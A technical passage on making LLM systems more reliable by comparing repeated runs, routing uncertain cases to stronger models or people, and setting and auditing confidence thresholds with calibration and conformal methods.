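A system can also run an agent several times from start to finish and compare the results. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 HotpotQA questions, for 8,000 runs in total. The agents could search for documents, read them and submit an answer. The table compares questions where a model's runs followed at most two distinct sequences of actions with questions where they followed at least four. The last two columns are for a system that answers only if three runs agree.

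| Model | Accuracy, at most 2 paths | Accuracy, at least 4 paths | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. A majority vote over the same three runs added at most 2 points. Mehta attributes the small gain from voting to systematic errors, since an early wrong action can send most runs toward the same wrong answer. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the runs followed at most two paths and the majority was wrong. Some of these apparent errors were only differences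 in wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

Gemini gained almost nothing from the agreement rule, although its number of paths separated right from wrong answers better than any other model's. Its runs apparently often reached the same wrong answer by different paths, so comparing only the answers would not have shown that the answer was doubtful.

The AUROC for predicting a wrong majority answer ranged from 0.62 for Claude to 0.78 for Gemini. These values are probably a little high because Mehta chose the best measure for each model on the same questions used to calculate them. Question difficulty explains part of the relationship. After Mehta controlled for it, the number of paths still predicted accuracy for three models but not for Claude.

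Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. However, agreement at that step predicted the final result with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60, so a system has to wait for the answers and can't rely on early agreement to spot failures and save money by stopping the remaining runs.

### Actions that cannot be repeated

Mehta's agents could only search and read, so one run could not affect the next. An agent that books flights could make three bookings in three runs. Even if the system cancels two of them, the later runs may have found fewer seats or different prices. Mehta notes that changes earlier runs make to a shared database also make the runs dependent on each other, so their agreement is harder to interpret.

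CATTS votes on proposed actions and carries out only one, which avoids repeated side effects. The chosen action can still be unsafe, because if all five samples propose the same wrong order, the agent places it without consulting the arbiter. Another option is to run the whole task several times in separate copies of the environment, compare the final states and apply one to the real system. That works for a code repository or a test database, but a developer cannot copy someone else's website or unsend an email.

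### Learned controllers

The methods so far mostly fix the extra step in advance and use a threshold to decide when to take it. A learned controller instead compares several possible steps. *Value-Conditioned Proposal Acquisition for Test-Time Reasoning* (Li and Xu, 2027) presents one called ValueFormation. After each sample from a small model, it chooses whether to stop, draw another sample or ask a reasoning model for one answer.

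The controller uses seven numbers from the vote: how much of the ten-sample limit it has used, the fraction of samples with a readable answer, the leader's share, the runner-up's share, the margin, the number of distinct answers relative to readable samples, and the entropy. Three logistic regressions turn these numbers into the estimated chance of a correct answer after each action. The controller then subtracts a price for the tokens that the action would use and takes the action with the highest result:

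$$U_a = \hat q_a - \lambda\,\frac{c_a}{1000}$$

Here *q̂* is the estimated chance of success, *c* is the expected number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per 1,000 tokens, in units of accuracy. Li and Xu set λ to 0.0025. An average call to the reasoning model used 4,602 tokens, so it had to raise the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points to be worth making. Suppose that after four samples the estimates are 0.60 for stopping, 0.65 for sampling up to the limit and 0.80 for calling the reasoning model. Subtracting the token penalties leaves 0.60, 0.643 and 0.788, so the controller calls the reasoning model.

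With Llama 3.1 8B as the small model, the controller scored 80.3% on MATH-500, compared with 62.5% for the best of eight baselines, none of which used the reasoning model. The controller used about a quarter as many tokens. Without access to the reasoning model, its accuracy fell to 59.9%. However, calling the reasoning model once for every problem scored 81.2% and used fewer tokens than the controller.

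On the easier GSM8K problems, the controller scored 92.7%, compared with 88.5% for always calling the reasoning model. Its main advantage is therefore that the same rules work for both easy and hard questions. It also worked with other small models without retraining. With Qwen3-14B, it beat the reasoning model alone by 7.3 points on GSM8K and 3.7 on MATH-500.

The votes helped the controller choose which problems to send to the reasoning model. It called the reasoning model on 85% of the MATH-500 problems where a separate set of the small model's samples contained no correct answer, and on 41% of the rest. Calling the reasoning model equally often but on random problems lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. On GSM8K, however, simple thresholds on the margin or entropy did as well as the controller. The estimates for the reasoning model came from only 60 training examples.

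To learn to choose between actions, a controller needs examples in which each action is the better one. *Resample or Reroute?* (2026) requires such examples before training a controller to choose between sampling again from the same model and switching to another. The study stopped at this check on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Had the check passed, a trained controller would still have had to beat both the best fixed action and a random mix that used each action as often as the controller did. *Think Again or Think Longer?* similarly recommends that any learned controller should at least clearly beat a low-compute rule before a developer takes on the work of running the controller.

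## Setting the threshold, abstaining and asking a person

Most of these ways to escalate need a threshold, and one copied from another system is unreliable. Developers therefore have to choose the threshold using labelled questions like those their users ask, then check it on questions they didn't use to set it.

### Choosing a threshold on labelled questions

Suppose a developer picks 500 recent questions at random, has people write the correct answers, and draws five samples per question from the weak model. An answer from the strong model costs as much as 30 samples from the weak one. The table gives invented results, with costs measured in weak-model samples.

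| Accept if the agreement share is | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate | 95% upper limit | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 250 | 5 | 2.0% | 4.2% | 20 |
| 0.8 or more | 350 | 13 | 3.7% | 5.8% | 14 |
| 0.6 or more | 430 | 33 | 7.7% | 10.1% | 9.2 |
| Anything | 500 | 75 | 15.0% | 17.9% | 5 |

A plot of these columns shows that as the threshold gets looser, the error rate among accepted answers (the selective risk) rises and the cost falls. If the developer wants at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong, a threshold of 0.8 appears to meet that target at 3.7%, but this figure comes from only 13 errors in 350 accepted answers. Another 350 could easily contain 20 errors, or 5.7%.

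The upper limit allows for this. For *k* errors among *n* accepted answers, it is the error rate *R* at which so few errors would occur only 5% of the time:

$$P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) = 0.05$$

At a threshold of 0.8, the upper limit on the error rate is 5.8%, so the developer can't rule out an error rate above 5%. Accepting only unanimous votes lowers the limit to 4.2%, which passes, but raises the cost from 14 to 20. With three times as many labelled questions and the same error rates, the limit at 0.8 would fall to 4.8%, so that threshold would pass too. Even a system that makes no errors needs at least 59 accepted answers to show that its error rate is below 5%.

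Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) start with the strictest threshold, move to looser ones, and stop at the first whose upper limit is too high. This keeps the chance of picking a bad threshold at the chosen 5%, however many thresholds there are to test.

Developers often use the same labelled questions to adjust the prompt, the temperature or the grouping of answers, which makes the results look better than they are. They should fix all these settings, then run the system once on fresh questions. If 240 of 500 new questions get unanimous votes and 6 of those 240 answers are wrong, the error rate is 2.5% and its upper limit is 4.9%, which supports keeping the threshold.

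### Baselines that a cascade has to beat

A cascade can meet its error target and still be a poor use of money. Suppose the strong model gets 95% of the same 500 questions right, but only 90% of the 150 that the cascade escalates at a threshold of 0.8. A single answer from the weak model is right 84% of the time.

| System | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Five weak samples, majority answer | 85.0% | 5 |
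| Strong model for every question | 95.0% | 30 |
| Five weak samples, 30% escalated at random | 88.0% | 14 |
| One weak or one strong answer, chosen at random | 88.9% | 14 |
| Cascade with a threshold of 0.8 | 94.4% | 14 |

Comparison with random escalation at the same rate shows whether the score picks useful questions to escalate. The other random system is a stricter test because it skips the votes and, for the same total cost, sends 45% of questions to the strong model. A fair comparison at equal cost should also include a larger vote from the weak model and a single mid-priced model, if one is available.

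In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade that grades answers and uses a score to decide which items to escalate to a strong model. The cascade was right on 90.2% of 4,850 items, compared with 90.0% for the strong model alone, at a third of the cost. Escalating items at random for the same money reached 89.0%, so choosing them by score added only 1.2 points.

### Turning a score into a probability

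Some developers know what an error costs but not what error rate they should tolerate. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, a wrong answer costs *c_w* and a human review costs *c_r*, accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c_w*. A review is cheaper when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_w}$$

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the best threshold if *p* is calibrated. When an error costs four times as much as a review, the system should ask a person whenever *p* is below 75%. The formula assumes that the person is always right.

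The agreement share can differ from the probability that an answer is right. In the example, 92 of the 100 answers with a share of exactly 0.8 were right. If an error costs as much as ten reviews, the threshold is 90%, so the system should accept these answers. If it compared the raw share of 0.8 with that threshold, it would send all 100 to a person.

Isotonic regression makes this conversion for any score. It fits a curve that never falls as the score rises, merging neighbouring groups whose accuracies are out of order. Suppose 20 of 40 answers with a share of 0.4 are right (50%), and 27 of 60 answers with a share of 0.6 are right (45%). Accuracy falls as the share rises, so the method gives both groups their joint accuracy of 47%.

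Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, applied isotonic regression to the average token margin of one greedy answer, so the method needs no repeated samples. A token margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Models with 4 and 12 billion parameters extracted details such as the camera and lens from 75,000 searches of a photo collection. Kotte fitted the curve on 30% of the searches, chose the threshold on another 20% and tested on the rest. Isotonic regression lowered the expected calibration error from 0.12 to 0.03, while temperature scaling, which adjusts all the confidences with a single number, lowered it to 0.08.

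The paper reports a 31% saving compared with using the large model for every search, but its cost formula leaves out the cost of running the small model on searches that then escalate to the large one. The reported costs imply that about 53% of searches escalated. Including the cost of both models for those searches reduces the saving to about 13%.

Isotonic regression keeps scores in the same order apart from ties, so a well-chosen threshold on the raw margins would send almost the same searches to the large model. Its benefit is that the threshold becomes a probability, which developers can compare with costs. This requires enough labels. When Li and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on small sets of labelled items, it improved the probabilities on one held-out benchmark and made them worse on two others.

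Leaving the decision to the model gives much less control. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and choose whether to act on them or ask a person. The models were told how accurate a simple predictor was in each kind of case. GPT-5-mini asked a person half of the time when that accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so when it was 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a review and letting it reason more raised its share of cost-optimal decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%.

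### What conformal abstention guarantees

A system can also abstain instead of escalating. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) describes a method that abstains when the majority answer has too few votes, with the threshold tuned on held-out questions. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues added a mathematical guarantee. Their system counted how many of ten further samples from Gemini Pro had the same meaning as its greedy answer, and abstained when the count was below a threshold.

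Their main rule picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where *n* is the number of labelled questions, *k* the number that the system would answer wrongly, and α the target. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 gives 14/501, or 2.8%, and 0.6 gives 34/501, or 6.8%. With a 5% target the rule picks 0.8, which failed the earlier test.

The rules give different results partly because they limit different things. The conformal rule limits the chance that the system answers and is wrong, across all questions, including those it abstains on. A system that answers a fifth of its questions and gets a quarter of those wrong still meets a 5% target. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled questions, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. Jung and colleagues instead limit the error rate among accepted answers, with high probability for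 each set.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their system on questions about when a person could have visited a place. With a 10% target and 3,200 labelled questions, it abstained on 11.2% and answered 6.5% wrongly. Match counts worked better than the answer's token probability on these questions, which often have long answers. The two methods worked about equally well on short trivia answers.

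A successor, *Pause and Reflect* by Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), applies the same rule to votes over 16 reasoned samples. The table gives its results for plain majority votes, with 200 labelled questions for each threshold.

| Model and questions | Accuracy without abstaining | Answered, 10% target | Accuracy | Answered, 5% target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, hardest MATH problems | 53.6% | 50% | 84.4% | 39% | 90.1% |
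| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 71.3% | 71% | 87.3% | 58% | 92.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 82.3% | 84% | 89.6% | 65% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH | 88.0% | 94% | 89.9% | 73% | 93.4% |

On the hardest problems, almost 10% of the accepted answers were wrong under a 5% target. The guarantee allows this because the system answered only 39% of those problems. Weighting the votes with a reward model mainly let the system answer more questions. For the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, it raised the share of questions answered at the 5% target from 65% to 80%.

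The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the labelled ones. Gu and colleagues used weighted votes to set a threshold for Gemma-4-E4B on GSM8K, with a 5% target, and then applied it to MATH. The system answered 34.1% of the MATH questions wrongly. With a 10% target, the rate was 40.9%. New thresholds set on 25 labelled MATH questions lowered it to 6.1%, but the system then answered only 19% of the questions. A new model version can also invalidate a threshold.

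No version guarantees that a particular answer is correct. The error rate is an average over all similar questions, and it can be much higher for those on a rare topic.

### Repeated verdicts from a judge model

Many developers use a language model as a judge to mark answers or choose the better of two responses. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict. Most tasks had a much lower rate, but on 8 of the 29 it was above 20% for each judge. On average, it took a majority vote of 11 verdicts to match the 50-verdict result 95% of the time.

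Repetition doesn't remove a bias that affects every verdict. On 21 of the 29 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favored the response shown first. To expose such a bias, a developer has to vary what the judge sees.

Jung and colleagues prompt the judge five times, with different examples of human preferences each time. Each prompt contains five examples, taken from a different annotator where the data allow it. They average the probability of each verdict across the prompts and use the highest average as the confidence. For GPT-4-turbo's judgments of summaries, this reduced the calibration error to 0.039, from 0.196 when using the probability from one prompt. The AUROC rose only from 0.731 to 0.755.

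Their cascade asks Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo, and abstains if none is confident enough. For comparisons of chatbot responses, they set the thresholds on 500 human-labelled examples so that accepted verdicts would match human preferences at least 85% of the time, with 90% confidence. The cascade met this target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data and accepted 63.2% of comparisons. GPT-4-turbo, with a threshold based on its observed error rate instead of an upper limit on that rate, accepted 60.9% but met the target in only 54.4% of splits.

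Varying the examples accounted for little of the gain in coverage. With one prompt per judge instead of five, the cascade still met the target about 90% of the time and accepted 60.9% of comparisons. It cost 66% as much as making one GPT-4-turbo call per comparison, compared with 285% for the five-prompt version.

Li and colleagues tested a newer cascade, in which a cheap judge called JEV returns a probability for each verdict and passes uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra. JEV judges each pair of responses in both orders and averages the probabilities, rather than sampling repeatedly. With a threshold fixed in advance, the cascade escalated 31% of 1,610 new pairs, was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much.

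To choose thresholds for new kinds of questions, they recommend running both judges on about 100 labelled items. For each item, *d* is 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the strong judge is right, and 0 otherwise. A threshold passes if

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

where *s_d* is the standard deviation of *d*. This makes it unlikely that the cascade loses more than two points of accuracy. Requiring only the average of *d* to be at least −0.02 would leave about a 45% chance of a larger loss, compared with about 5% under the stricter rule. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

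Swapping the order helps most with judges that change their verdict while stating high confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaging both orders raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.817 to 0.905. Averaging made almost no difference for JEV, which rarely changed a confident verdict. On open-ended prose without a reference text, JEV's confidence averaged 0.91 but predicted its errors no better than chance, so no threshold would have helped.

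When the judges remain unsure, the last resort is usually to ask a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds an earlier step in which the judge searches the web and tries again.

### Human review and random audits

Some of the cases that reach a person have no clear answer, and one more reviewer can't settle a question that divides experts. Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each chatbot comparison. On average, 81.5% of people agreed with the majority where the cascade abstained, compared with 90.2% where it gave a verdict.

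*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates this kind of disagreement from the judge's uncertainty about expert opinion. In a test on sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled, using the estimated uncertainty about expert opinion to choose a tenth of the pairs for further labels removed 83% more error than using total uncertainty. However, picking the pairs with the fewest existing labels, which requires no model of uncertainty, did about as well.

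If people review only split votes, they never see self-consistent errors. Suppose a system handles 12,000 questions a month, of which 10,000 get unanimous votes. People review the other 2,000 answers and correct 400 errors. Those corrections don't show how many of the unanimous answers are wrong.

A random audit of unanimous answers can estimate how many are wrong. If reviewers check 200 and find 6 errors, the estimated error rate is 3%, or about 300 errors a month. In that case, reviewing split votes caught only about 400 of 700 errors. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is 5.8%, so there could be as many as 580 errors a month among unanimous answers. If reviewers instead found no errors in 300 answers, the upper limit would be about 1%.

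The two groups need separate error rates because reviewers check every split vote but only a few unanimous ones. In the example, the system's error rate before review is about 700/12,000, or 5.8%, but pooling all the checked answers would give 406/2,200, or 18%. The audited answers also have to be chosen at random rather than from user complaints, because users may not notice a plausible mistake. Reviewers should preferably answer the question themselves before seeing the model's answer, so that a confident explanation doesn't sway them.

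Auditors should look into the cause of each apparent error, as benchmark results show. Gu and colleagues found 35 of 1,300 MATH questions on which all 16 of Qwen3-14B's samples gave the same answer and the grading program marked it wrong. At least 24 of those answers were correct but in a different form, such as −1/4 instead of −0.25, so the real rate of unanimous errors was at most 0.8% of the questions, not 2.7%. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, in 37% of the wrong answers that the system accepted, most of the winning votes came from samples that were cut off when they ran out of space and happened to end on the same number.

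Audits need to continue after launch because users' questions and the provider's model can both change. If the error rate among unanimous answers rises from 3% to 8%, an audit of 200 of these answers will typically find 16 errors instead of 6. The developer then has a reason to set the threshold again and can use the audited answers as some of the new labels.
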